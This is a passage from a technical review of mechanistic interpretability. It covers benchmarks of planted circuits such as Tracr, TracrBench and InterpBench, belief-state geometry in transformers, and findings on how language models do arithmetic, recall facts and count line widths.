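Given an input x, the MLP outputs roughly a sum of all the value vectors, each weighted by the square of the dot product between its key and x. If x is one of the keys and all keys have length one, the right value gets a weight of 1. A fact whose key has a dot product of 0.1 with x gets a weight of only 0.01. Many such small contributions can still add up, so the MLP has a limited capacity. For evenly spread vectors, the right value beats every other by a margin of at least

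1 − C √(F log F / (m d)),

where m is now the number of hidden units and C is a constant. Since m × d is proportional to the number of weights W, the MLP can store on the order of W / log W facts, again the theoretical optimum up to a constant.

A fact counts as stored if its margin is above zero, but a transformer needs a larger margin to use it. Attention never isolates the key perfectly, so the MLP receives a slightly wrong input, and the transformer can't recall a fact with a tiny margin. In Garcia and colleagues' tests, transformers could not use all the stored facts until the smallest margin was well above zero.

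Because B is a sum with one term per fact, a tester knows exactly what each fact added to the weights, and could use this to score methods that read facts from a network or edit them. But every term is spread over the same hidden units, so a circuit discovery method that looks for whole components can only identify the MLP, which is correct for every fact but gives little information about any of them.

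Garcia and colleagues also proved that, subject to a technical condition, any MLP with one hidden layer is exactly equivalent to a weighted lookup over enough of its own inputs and outputs. This holds for an MLP that computes parity as well as for one that stores capitals. Correctly describing an MLP as a memory is therefore no evidence that it memorises facts rather than following a rule.

### Compiling one language model into another

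A compiler can also start from a trained network instead of a handwritten program. In *LM²*, Chawla and Dhiman (November 2026) trained a small language model to generate children's stories, compiled it, and placed it inside Qwen3.5-0.8B. Qwen answers ordinary messages itself and passes story requests to the compiled model.

The small model predicts one character at a time from the last 16 characters. It also has eight memory tables, which record what followed a similar stretch of text the last time it occurred in the story. Three hidden layers process this information. Each hidden unit adds up whole numbers and outputs 1 if the sum z reaches a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. Two ordinary MLP units reproduce this exactly:

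max(0, z − θ + 1) − max(0, z − θ).

This gives 1 when z is at least θ and 0 when it is smaller. Qwen's 16-bit format represents every whole number up to 256 exactly, so Chawla and Dhiman restricted the weights during training to keep the sums within that range. In 300-character test runs, the compiled model's output matched the original's character for character.

The small model has 5.7 million nonzero weights. It gives the highest score to the right character 76.0% of the time, and its loss on unseen stories is 1.145 bits per character, or a typical probability of 45% for the right character. The conventional model stories260K has only 260,000 parameters but does better, at 0.894 bits, or 54%. Chawla and Dhiman suggest that the restrictions on the small model may explain the gap, but they did not test each restriction separately. The combined model is 18.1 GB, although Qwen's own 0.8 billion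 parameters would fit into about 1.6 GB.

The compiled circuit also chooses characters by a deterministic rule that only resembles random sampling. It adds a fixed table of irregular numbers to the scores and picks the character with the highest total, reusing the table every 128 characters. This reduced repetition in the samples from 64% to 4% of short passages.

If LM² were used to test interpretability methods, the ground truth would be better for some parts of the model than for others. Chawla and Dhiman designed the memory tables, so a tester knows what they do and where they are. In short training runs, the tables lowered the loss from 1.379 to 1.274 bits. The weights of the three hidden layers came from training, and compiling a trained network copies its statistical knowledge without explaining it. A tester could list every one of these weights, but nobody has described the algorithm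 they carry out.

### Training on data from a known process

Researchers can also plant the structure in the training data instead of in the network. For example, they can generate the data with a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between hidden states and emits a token at each step. Because they define the process, they can calculate the best possible prediction after any sequence of tokens. A transformer trained on the data should make predictions that approach these.

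Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, use a simple example process that emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats forever. An observer who joins partway through doesn't know which step comes next. The observer's belief state is the set of probabilities they assign to the three steps.

| Bits seen | Next step emits 0 | Next step emits 1 | Next step is random | Chance that the next bit is 1 |
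|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The second row follows from Bayes' rule. The step that emits 1 always produces a 1, and the random step does so half the time, so their probabilities of 1/3 become weights of 1/3 and 1/6. Dividing by the total of 1/2 gives 2/3 and 1/3. The process then advances one step, so each probability moves to the next step. In general, if η is the belief and T(x) is the matrix of probabilities of emitting x while moving from one state to another, the new belief is ηT(x) divided by the sum of its entries.

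The last two rows give the same probability for the next bit but represent different beliefs. After 1, 0, 1, the bit after next is certainly 0, while after 1, 0 it is 0 a quarter of the time. A model that predicts well over longer stretches has to distinguish such cases.

Shai and colleagues trained transformers on two harder processes and looked for the beliefs in the residual stream. The first, Mess3, has three hidden states, and its possible beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. A linear map from 64 dimensions to two recovered this fractal. The map also worked on held-out inputs and failed when the team shuffled the beliefs among the inputs.

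In Mess3, however, the next-token probabilities determine the belief, so this result can't show whether the transformer represents the belief or only the next-token prediction. The second process emits two random bits and then a third that depends on both, and many of its 36 beliefs lead to the same next-token prediction. The distances between the transformer's representations matched the distances between beliefs closely (R² = 0.95) and those between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The team found these beliefs only by combining the activations of all layers.

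In these experiments, it is known what the network should represent, but not how it computes it. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) works out part of the mechanism for Mess3. The formula above updates the belief one token at a time, whereas an attention layer processes all tokens at once. In the paper's one-layer transformer, attention starts from the average belief and adds a separate correction for each earlier token. The attention weights depend almost entirely on distance and shrink by a constant factor with each step back, to 55% of the previous weight in one example. The results form a different fractal from that of the ideal beliefs, and the MLP then brings them close to those beliefs. RASP's yes-or-no selectors have no direct counterpart to this fading attention, so a programmer who planted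 Bayes' rule in the obvious way would plant a different circuit.

Even the ideal belief can have more than one natural representation. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five small processes run side by side, merging their outputs into single tokens so that nothing in the data marked the five parts. A single belief about all the processes together needs 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 10 in total. The transformers ended up using about 10, even in larger versions with room for more. When the team linked the processes so that separate beliefs lost information, the transformers still began with separate beliefs and only later added dimensions. A tester who knew the process could not have predicted from that alone which representation to expect at a given point in training.

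A network's encoding may also drift away from the ideal beliefs during very long training. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 small transformers on Mess3 for 10 million steps, and both their predictions and their encoding of the beliefs kept improving. In a single run of 100 million steps, the encoding began to drift from the ideal beliefs about halfway through, then seemed to level off. A finite transformer can't compute the beliefs exactly, so it may settle on a nearby representation that it can compute. One run is weak evidence, but a benchmark that used the ideal beliefs as ground truth would count this difference as an error of the interpretability method.

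A linear map can also find information that a network doesn't use. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) tests for this by intervening on transformers trained on interacting processes. These transformers, too, keep separate beliefs about the parts, and replacing one belief with its value from another situation changes the model's behaviour accordingly.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports that large language models form this geometry from sequences in their prompts. Most of the processes that generate these sequences have hidden states that the next-token probabilities don't determine, which avoids the ambiguity of Mess3. The hidden process behind ordinary text is unknown, so any geometry found there can't be checked against known beliefs. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested a search method on a small transformer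 with known beliefs, then applied it to Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model, and found 13 groups of features with a promising shape. Levinson treats them as preliminary, because features can form such a shape without encoding beliefs.

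## Which tasks the benchmark suites contain

The tasks in TracrBench and InterpBench, the two main collections of planted circuits, are short, exact procedures, such as reversing a list or squaring every number in it. Most of InterpBench's tasks don't need attention. Almost none of the tasks in either collection involve recalling stored facts, combining weighted cues or forming beliefs about hidden states. This is largely a result of how researchers chose the tasks.

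### How a task enters a suite

Thurnherr and Scheurer began TracrBench by asking language models for concrete algorithms. They picked suitable ones by hand and took others from an earlier paper. They wanted simple algorithms that turn one sequence into another and that vary in subject and difficulty. A task can only enter the benchmark this way if someone can describe it in a sentence or two, which rules out most of what a language model learns from data.

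RASP also requires the output to be as long as the input, so some tasks take an odd form. The program that inserts zeros between the numbers in a list drops the second half of the list to make room. The one that evaluates a polynomial repeats its answer at every position.

GPT-4 then wrote 49 of the 121 programs correctly. People wrote the other 72, so this step removed no tasks from TracrBench. Without that manual work, the suite would have been much easier. In a later test on 101 of the tasks, GPT-4 Turbo solved 57, but its score fell to 0.29 out of 1 when tasks were weighted by the number of RASP functions in their programs. Gupta and colleagues did rely on GPT-4 for 26 of InterpBench's programs, and took another 59 from TracrBench.

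The next filter is compilation, which removes programs that Tracr can't handle, such as those that average arbitrary numbers. Thurnherr and Scheurer also compared each program's outputs with those of a Python function, but this doesn't guarantee that a program computes what its name describes. Their published prime-number test classifies 0, 1 and 4 as prime because its loop never divides them by anything. Such an error goes undetected if the Python function has it too. It doesn't matter in a test of circuit discovery, since the circuit has the same parts either way.

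InterpBench adds another filter by training its models with SIIT. The 16 main models have perfect test scores, and the lowest score on the interchange tests among the 69 later models is 99.900%. The training settings for the later models include a stopping threshold of 99.9%. If training can't get a model near that level, the task is left out of the suite, however well its program compiles.

### Most of the tasks are elementwise

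In an elementwise task, the output at each position depends only on that position's token and index. Gupta and colleagues describe each of the 69 later tasks in a short phrase. Judging by these descriptions, 46 of the tasks are elementwise, including 43 of the 59 from TracrBench.

| What the task does | Tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces each token with a function of it | 33 | Sine, cube, next prime |
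| Tests or classifies each token | 9 | Is it prime? Is it positive, negative or zero? |
| Uses the index as well as the token | 4 | Set every third element to zero |
| Counts tokens or computes frequencies | 6 | How many elements are smaller than this one? |
| Moves tokens to other positions | 6 | Reverse the sequence |
| Uses the sequence's length or maximum | 5 | Divide each element by the length |
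| Compares tokens across the sequence | 5 | Are all elements equal? |
| Unclear | 1 | Sum the last two digits of a number |

The first three rows are the elementwise tasks. The counts are based on the task descriptions, not the programs, and a task counts as elementwise only if its description leaves no real doubt. This rule excludes the task in the last row. That task is probably elementwise, since InterpBench's numbering roughly follows TracrBench's list, whose first task is to replace each number with the sum of its digits. One of the included tasks is debatable, because InterpBench describes it as "Check if each number is divisible by 3", but TracrBench's wording could mean a single verdict on the whole sequence. Depending on how these two tasks are classified, the total is between 45 and 47.

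The 16 main tasks are more balanced. Seven clearly need attention, including the two that compute fractions and one that removes consecutive duplicates. For eight others, such as spotting spam keywords, abbreviating each word and classifying emojis, every summary statistic for the effect of the circuit's components has the same value, which suggests that each circuit has only one component. The descriptions of these tasks suggest that they are elementwise too.

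Task descriptions need checking because they can conflict. Gupta and colleagues call the remaining main task "Identity", but the file list in iarcuschin's *Update metadata*, an early revision of the released benchmark, describes it as filling gaps between tokens. The answer key for this task is also questionable because it includes a component that changed the output in 0% of swaps, to the nearest percent. A circuit discovery method that correctly ignored this component would lose marks.

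The 16 main tasks and the 69 later ones both include removing consecutive duplicates, so there are 84 different tasks. If the eight tasks that appear to have one component are elementwise, the elementwise total is 54 of 84, or 64%.

### Which tasks were lost on the way

TracrBench itself is more varied than the part of it that reached InterpBench. Its published list names 101 tasks, about half of them elementwise.

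| | TracrBench's list | TracrBench tasks in InterpBench |
|---|---|---|
| Elementwise | 50 | 43 |
| Need attention | 49 | 15 |
| Unclear | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 101 | 59 |

All 15 attention tasks in the right-hand column appear in TracrBench's list, so InterpBench includes fewer than a third of TracrBench's attention tasks. Those it omits include sorting, finding the median, recognising palindromes and adding each element to the next. InterpBench does include at least 41 of the 50 elementwise tasks.

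Gupta and colleagues don't explain why the other TracrBench programs are missing, but training is a likely cause. Of the eight later models with the lowest interchange scores (99.900% to 99.945%), seven have tasks that need attention, although only 22 of the 69 tasks do. Attention tasks therefore seem to lie closer to the cut-off, and others like them may have fallen below it. Gupta and colleagues also tried several combinations of loss weights and up to 3,000 passes through the data, so a task that failed with one setting could be tried again with another.

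If this explanation is right, the filter favours algorithms that are easy to train into a small transformer. These tend to have few components, so they may also be easy to find.

### Different functions, same circuit

The elementwise tasks differ more in name than in mechanism. Testing for primes and computing a sine require very different Python programs. The program for primes tries one divisor after another in a loop, but Tracr runs this loop in advance for every possible token, so the compiled transformer only looks up the answer.

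iarcuschin's *Add new models*, a later addition to the benchmark, contains answer keys for ten tasks, and seven of them are identical: those for absolute value, the Fibonacci numbers, rounding, sine, arcsine, moving up to a multiple of three, and moving down to a multiple of three. A circuit discovery method therefore has to find the same components in all seven tasks.

Elementwise tasks do not all have the same circuit. The answer-key files for limiting numbers to a range, and for doubling a number and subtracting its index, are about twice as large as the seven identical ones, so they probably list more connections.

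For some tasks, even the training problem may be the same. Gupta and colleagues report three scores for every later model: its accuracy and its results on the interchange and strictness tests. Fourteen tasks have exactly the same scores, 100%, 100% and 99.999%:

- adding one, subtracting one, subtracting a constant, doubling and tripling
- the square, cube, square root and cube root
- the exponential, arctangent, and hyperbolic sine, cosine and tangent.

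All of these functions increase steadily when the inputs are zero or positive. InterpBench treats their outputs as categories, so the model learns to pick an option from a list and never handles the output as a number. If the options are in numerical order, every increasing function has the same solution, which matches the smallest input to the first option, the next to the second, and so on. The models for doubling and arctangent have the same size, loss weights and random seed, and the same 11 output options. Negation and arccosine, which both decrease steadily, also share a set of scores that no other task has.

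These 14 tasks are most likely a single training problem with 14 sets of output labels. If so, the 46 elementwise tasks contain at most 33 different problems, and a suite provides less independent evidence than its number of tasks suggests.

These models are also tiny. A typical elementwise model has two layers with four heads each, a residual stream of four dimensions, and 384 weights in its attention and MLP matrices. A circuit discovery method chooses among eight heads and two MLP layers, and the correct answer is often a single MLP layer. Inputs are usually no longer than 10 tokens. The main exception is a second version of `frac_prevs`, which accepts 60 tokens and has 345,600 weights.

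### What the circuits are made of

Most TracrBench programs are short. Thurnherr and Scheurer measure a program's length by its number of RASP functions, including references to `tokens` and `indices`. They prefer this to counting lines of code because much of a program can be ordinary Python, as in the test for primes. Most programs have 3 to 10 functions, with a peak around 6, and the longest has 43.

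The AgenticInterpBench benchmark provides a more direct check on InterpBench. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* to test whether AI agents can explain what the parts of a known circuit do. They took 84 InterpBench models, traced each circuit component back to the RASP variable it computes, and labelled its role by hand.

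The 84 circuits have 163 components in total, an average of 1.94 each. The smallest circuits have one component and the largest has 10. MLP layers account for 120 of the components and attention heads for the other 43.

| Role | Type | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Apply a function to a single value | MLP | 72 |
| Combine two or more values | MLP | 33 |
| Detect a property and give a yes-or-no signal | MLP | 15 |
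| Summarise several positions, for example by counting | Attention | 32 |
| Copy content from one position to another | Attention | 11 |

The most common role, with 72 components, is a plain mapping from one value to another. Only 11 components copy content between positions.

These figures come from the programs, so they can be used to check the count from descriptions. Since there are only 43 attention heads, at least 41 of the 84 circuits have none. The number without heads must be higher if some circuits have several, so the estimate of 54 elementwise tasks is plausible. If each of those 54 circuits had one component, the other 30 would average about 3.6.

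Khan and colleagues left out InterpBench's two models that perform indirect object identification. The circuit for this task is so well known that an agent might remember published explanations of it instead of investigating the model. The exclusion makes the test fairer, but it also removes the only task in InterpBench whose circuit came from a language model.

### Programs generated at random

Random programs offer a way around human preferences. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, needed far more programs than anyone could write, because they wanted to train a network to translate a transformer's weights back into RASP. Their generator works as follows:

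1. It starts with a pool of available variables that contains only `tokens` and `indices`.
2. It picks one of five RASP functions at random and fills in its inputs with suitable variables from the pool.
3. It adds the result to the pool and repeats the second step until the pool is large enough.
4. It then continues in the same way but removes each variable once a function has used it. Functions usually have several inputs but only one output, so the pool shrinks to a single variable, which is the program's output.

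Thurnherr and Riesen generated about 533,000 programs of 5 to 12 lines, but human choices still influenced what the programs contained. The generator picks functions about as often as they occur in handwritten programs, and it takes elementwise functions from fixed lists. Because of Tracr's limits, Thurnherr and Riesen rejected programs that caused compiler errors or averaged arbitrary numbers. They also rejected programs with more than two functions of two variables, since these could take minutes to compile.

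Choosing programs at random also produces less variety than the number of programs suggests. In a sample of 10,000 programs, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program on all 1,000 test inputs, although only about 5% had the same code as another program. This overlap could be useful in a benchmark, because pairs of programs with the same behaviour but different steps would test whether a method can tell mechanisms apart.

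The larger problem is that the programs have no recognisable purpose. Even a short one can take a person some minutes to understand. Thurnherr and Scheurer object that such programs don't correspond to realistic algorithms, which is one reason they started from named tasks. A random suite avoids favouring familiar algorithms, but its average task is no closer to what a language model does. The mix of programs depends on how the suite's designers weight the functions, and nobody has shown that trained networks contain programs in similar proportions.

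### Choosing tasks in natural models

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks that language models already perform instead of planting circuits. The benchmark has two parts. One tests whether methods find the components responsible for a task, and the other tests whether they find where a model represents a particular variable. Both parts use the following four tasks.

| Task | What the model does | Examples in the dataset |
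|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | Completes a sentence with the right name | 40,000 |
| Arithmetic | Adds or subtracts numbers of up to two digits | About 75,000 |
| Multiple choice | Answers a question about an object's colour, which the prompt has just stated | 260 |
| AI2 Reasoning Challenge | Answers school science questions | 7,500 |

Mueller and colleagues chose the first two because researchers had studied them extensively and the last two because they had not. They wanted to check that methods had not improved only on a few familiar tasks. The part about variables also includes questions about cities, such as which continent Paris is on. The science and city questions require stored knowledge, which TracrBench and InterpBench barely test.

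Natural models also limit the choice of tasks. A circuit for a task means little if the model can't do the task. GPT-2 small gets only 6% of the multiple-choice questions and 3% of the science questions right, so it appears only in the name task. In the part about components, arithmetic is limited to Llama 3.1 because the other capable models split numbers into separate digits. This leaves 11 combinations of model and task, counting the easy and hard science questions separately. The part about variables also discards every example that the model gets wrong.

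In return for more realistic tasks, the benchmark gives up a known answer. It can't check which components a method got right, so it measures how well the proposed circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. Let m be the difference between the model's scores for the correct answer and for the answer that would be correct on a second, altered input. The faithfulness of a circuit C in a network N is

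f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

m(C) is the difference when every component outside the circuit takes its activation from the altered input, and m(∅) is the difference when all components do. If m is 4 for the full model, m(∅) is −4 and m(C) is 2, then f = (2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.75. The benchmark measures f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, so that a method gets credit for finding small circuits.

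Two different circuits can both have a faithfulness of 1, for example if the model contains two mechanisms that can each perform the task. A faithfulness score doesn't show which mechanism the model normally relies on, or whether it uses both. It also doesn't show what any component computes.

The search for variables has a similar weakness, which is clearest in the addition task. Mueller and colleagues assumed that models record whether to carry a one, as people do when they add on paper, and tested whether methods could find this variable. Every method did poorly. The methods may have failed, the models may have no such variable, or they may encode it in a form that these methods can't detect. If the models had been built with a carry variable, the poor results could only be due to the methods.

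Mueller and colleagues' benchmark includes one planted model, made in the same way as those in InterpBench. The model performs indirect object identification. Because its true connections are known, the benchmark can score methods by whether they rank those connections above the rest. It has no planted models for the multiple-choice, arithmetic and science tasks.

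## How large language models compute, as far as is known

Most planted circuits follow one exact procedure on a short input and keep each variable in its own dimensions. Researchers have analyzed enough natural models to check how typical this is. Their evidence comes mainly from models with six to eight billion parameters, along with Llama3-70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable and may compute differently.

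### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Arithmetic is an obvious place to look for exact procedures, since children learn them at school. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They tested all four basic operations, but only on problems that the model solved correctly and whose numbers each fit in a single token.

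The team found the overall circuit with interchange interventions on each attention head and MLP layer. In Llama3-8B, a few heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, and the MLP layers in the second half of the network produce the answer there. The circuit kept 96% of the model's performance when the team replaced the activations of all other components with their averages. Performance was measured by how close the correct answer's score came to the highest score.

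The circuit resembles a compiled program except inside its MLP layers. About 200 neurons (hidden units) per layer, or 1.5% of the total, are enough for correct answers, and most of these respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One neuron becomes active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Another type responds when the first number is even. Each of these rules slightly raises the scores of many possible answers, and the correct one ends up with the highest score. For example, if one rule favours 150 to 180, another favours 140 to 165 and a third favours numbers ending in 8, only 158 fits all three.

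Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such pattern. The labels are approximate, because people defined the patterns and an overlap of just over 60% counted as a match. But the labels are still useful for predicting what the neurons contribute. Switching off all neurons matched to one pattern lowered accuracy on the problems it applies to from 95% to about 66% on average, and had less effect on other problems.

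The model still solved most of the affected problems because other rules supported the same answer. In a typical compiled program, removing one step breaks the calculation. Here each rule matters to some degree but none is essential, so the circuit has no sharp boundary.

Pythia accumulated the rules gradually during training. The team examined saved versions starting from step 23,000, the first that was good at arithmetic, and found no sign of a different mechanism that the rules later replaced.

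### Numbers as positions on dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, approached the same question through the way models represent numbers. In GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, they could approximate the representation of a number a by a linear function of nine quantities:

a, together with cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The first quantity is the number's size. Each cosine and sine pair gives a point on a circle, like the position of a dial's hand that goes round once every T numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole code a generalised helix. To add two numbers, a model can add their angles on each dial. For 36 + 59, the hand positions in fractions of a turn are as follows.

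| Numbers per turn | 36 | 59 | Sum | What the sum's position means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6/10 | 9/10 | 5/10 | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36/100 | 59/100 | 95/100 | It is 95, if below 100 |

The last dial alone determines the answer, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it. They are on opposite sides of the first dial, so the smaller dials help separate answers that are close together.

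To test whether GPT-J uses this code, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on one sum and replaced its representation of the first number with the nine-quantity approximation of a different number. This raised the score of the new correct answer by 7.21. Inserting the other number's true activation raised the score by 8.34, and inserting an approximation from nine powers of a raised it by only 3.09.

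In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring both codes to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build the code for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the middle layers combine the two codes using identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they could not isolate this calculation. The code for the sum explained less of Llama3.1-8B's behaviour than of GPT-J's, and the helix worked less well for division, multiplication and solving a simple equation.

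The helix represents the numbers 0 to 99 in nine dimensions, so it fits neither of Tracr's two kinds of variable. A categorical variable would need 100 dimensions for these numbers, and a numerical variable would use one.

### The same adder for sums and months

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that fit both the partial rules and the dials, which had looked like rival explanations. In layer 18, 28 neurons carry out most of the addition. As the sum increases, each becomes active every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers, and it writes to the dial with the same period. A neuron that responds to odd sums can therefore look like a partial rule until it is examined with its group, where it looks like part of a dial.

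These 28 neurons make up about 0.2% of the layer's MLP. Switching them off reduced accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, whereas switching off all the others in that MLP reduced it only to 86%. Switching off just the two neurons with period 2 moved probability from the correct answer to its neighbours, as the dial picture predicts. The reconciliation covers only addition, and many of the rules Nikankin and colleagues found concern ranges of numbers or other operations.

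Llama uses the same neurons to answer questions such as "what month is six months after August?" It represents the months in a circle, but it first adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and only later converts 14 to February. To show this, Feucht and colleagues took the part of the residual stream that holds the result of a month question and copied it into an ordinary sum. In over 60% of cases the model then gave the predicted number, sometimes with an unexplained 100 added, and it never named a month. A programmer would probably plant addition on a 12-month cycle for this task instead.

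The test also showed that when the model answered a question about months incorrectly, such as which month is twenty months after October, it had still computed the correct sum in 63% of interventions. In those cases it failed when converting the sum to a month, a step that Feucht and colleagues did not analyse.

The way text is split into tokens can affect which mechanism forms. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) describes models trained from scratch on addition. If the answer spans several tokens, the model has to compute remainders after division by 1,000, and circular codes develop. If the answer fits in a single token, several strategies work, and the result depends on the training algorithm. A benchmark with one planted adder therefore covers only one of the mechanisms that training can produce for the same task.

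### Several routes to one answer

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using a method Anthropic introduced in *Circuit Tracing*. They trained a more interpretable component, with 30 million features, to imitate the model's MLP layers, then traced how those features influence each other and the output on a particular prompt. Because the imitation is imperfect, they treated the graphs of these influences as hypotheses and tested them by changing features in the original model.

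For 36 + 59, the graph shows two parallel routes. One uses approximate sizes to place the sum near 92. The other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying a one, which doesn't match the graph. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports similar signals for the last digit and the tens digit in single neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so they are not unique to Claude or to the method used to make the graph.

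The feature for adding 6 and 9 also becomes active in text that contains no explicit sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. There it helps Claude predict the year, 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the team replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

Recalling facts in several steps can also involve parallel routes. Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce the answer. When researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento", so the intermediate step affects the output. But the Dallas features also raise the score of "Austin" directly.

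Lindsey and colleagues found several routes on almost every prompt they examined. Models made with SIIT differ because the strictness loss penalises any effect from outside the specified circuit. A designer could specify two routes, but training would remove any backup route the designer left out.

The way Claude rhymes is even less like the planted tasks. After a first line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" become active before the second line begins, and they influence the words that lead up to the rhyme. The team found such features in about half of the poems it examined. When it inserted a different target word in 25 poems, the line ended with that word 70% of the time. Tracr's models produce their whole output in one pass, so they can't select a word first and then generate the words that lead up to it.

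### Counting characters along a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model has to count the characters in the current line, infer the width from earlier lines and check whether the next word fits. It also has to learn how many characters each token contains.

A transformer compiled by Tracr counts exactly with one head and one MLP layer, but it would need 150 dimensions to store the counts 1 to 150 in a form that a selector can use. In Claude, character counts in this range lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of its variation. Ten features cover the curve, and each is active over a range, such as 35 to 55 characters, that overlaps with its neighbours' ranges.

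A single dimension would take even less space, but a head could not use it to pick out the point where the line is nearly full, for the same reason that Tracr's selectors need categorical variables. With a curve, the head's matrix can rotate the code for each count so that it lines up with the code for a slightly larger line width. The attention score then peaks just before the end of the line, whatever the width.

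One such head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads that respond most strongly at different distances. Later layers represent the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

The counting is spread over many heads. In the first layer, each of five important heads makes a rough estimate by multiplying a number of tokens by the average token length, about four characters, and then adjusting for unusually long or short tokens. Their combined output predicts the count with an R² of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect, and eleven heads across two layers reach 0.97. The count is still approximate after the second layer, where classifiers that read it from the residual stream were typically off by about five characters.

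Claude's method can also fail in ways that a compiled counter would not. In code diffs, the symbols "@@" mark positions where it makes sense to restart the count. When Gurnee and colleagues put "@@" into ordinary prose, heads that normally attend to the last line break also attended to "@@", and the model no longer predicted the next line break correctly. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. A complete description of this counter would have to include such exceptions.

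T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports features with similar overlapping ranges in openly available models. It also reports that automatically generated labels often don't describe what these features do in counting.

The task uses only slightly more context than most planted tasks. A line of 150 characters is about 40 tokens long, and Claude usually needs two complete lines to infer the width. Gurnee and colleagues did not determine how Claude combines the widths of several earlier lines. Nikankin and colleagues used arithmetic prompts of only four tokens. These studies therefore provide much better evidence about codes and parallel routes than about computation over thousands of tokens.

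### Recalling facts

In the standard account, factual recall has three stages. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", early attention layers first gather information about the name at its last token. MLP layers then add facts about Merkel at that token. Finally, the last position in the prompt retrieves the fact that completes the sentence, "German".

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, examined the second stage in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They looked for a minimal path, a set of layers that is enough to produce the fact and from which no layer can be removed. Their search works as follows:

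1. It finds the earliest layer after which the representation of the name needs no further processing.
2. It passes the name's representation through only some of the layers up to that point. The layers in between receive activations from a prompt about another person, such as Bill Gates.
3. It skips as many layers as possible at each step while the model still answers "German". If the answer changes to "English", it has skipped too many.

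For most facts, the path contained several layers with gaps between them, so no single layer retrieved the fact. Most facts also had at least one alternative path, which was longer and ended later in the network. The model normally uses the shorter path but can use an alternative when researchers intervene.

The best place to edit a fact is often not where standard methods locate it. Hochman and colleagues think this may be because several layers transform the representation in turn. If so, an edit may work at any necessary step, including one that does not store the fact.

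*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for a more localised mechanism. They searched seven models for neurons that respond consistently to one person or place, using 200 well-known examples. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best candidate was in the first six layers for 99% of the examples. Reversing and amplifying the neuron for Barack Obama reduced the model's recall of facts about Obama to about 12% of its normal level, while recall about Donald Trump hardly changed. Of the 200 neurons, 131 had a selective effect of this kind.

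The team then asked the model questions such as "Who is the spouse of X?", gave X the average representation of many names, and activated a single neuron. They used 109 questions that the model could answer when the real name was present. The correct answer was among the top five predictions for 63.3% of these questions when they activated the right neuron, compared with 1.8% when they activated no neuron or the wrong one. They chose the strength of the activation separately for each name, which may make the result look better than a fixed strength would.

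The two studies are compatible, because a neuron can identify Obama without storing every fact about him, and later layers still have to derive his spouse or birthplace from that identity. Yona and colleagues also found that such neurons had weaker effects in the other six models, which included versions of the two that Hochman and colleagues studied. The best current account is therefore that a model identifies the person or place early, sometimes largely through one neuron, and then computes each fact over several layers. The planted fact stores described earlier instead keep all their facts in a single MLP.

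### Mechanisms that resemble short programs

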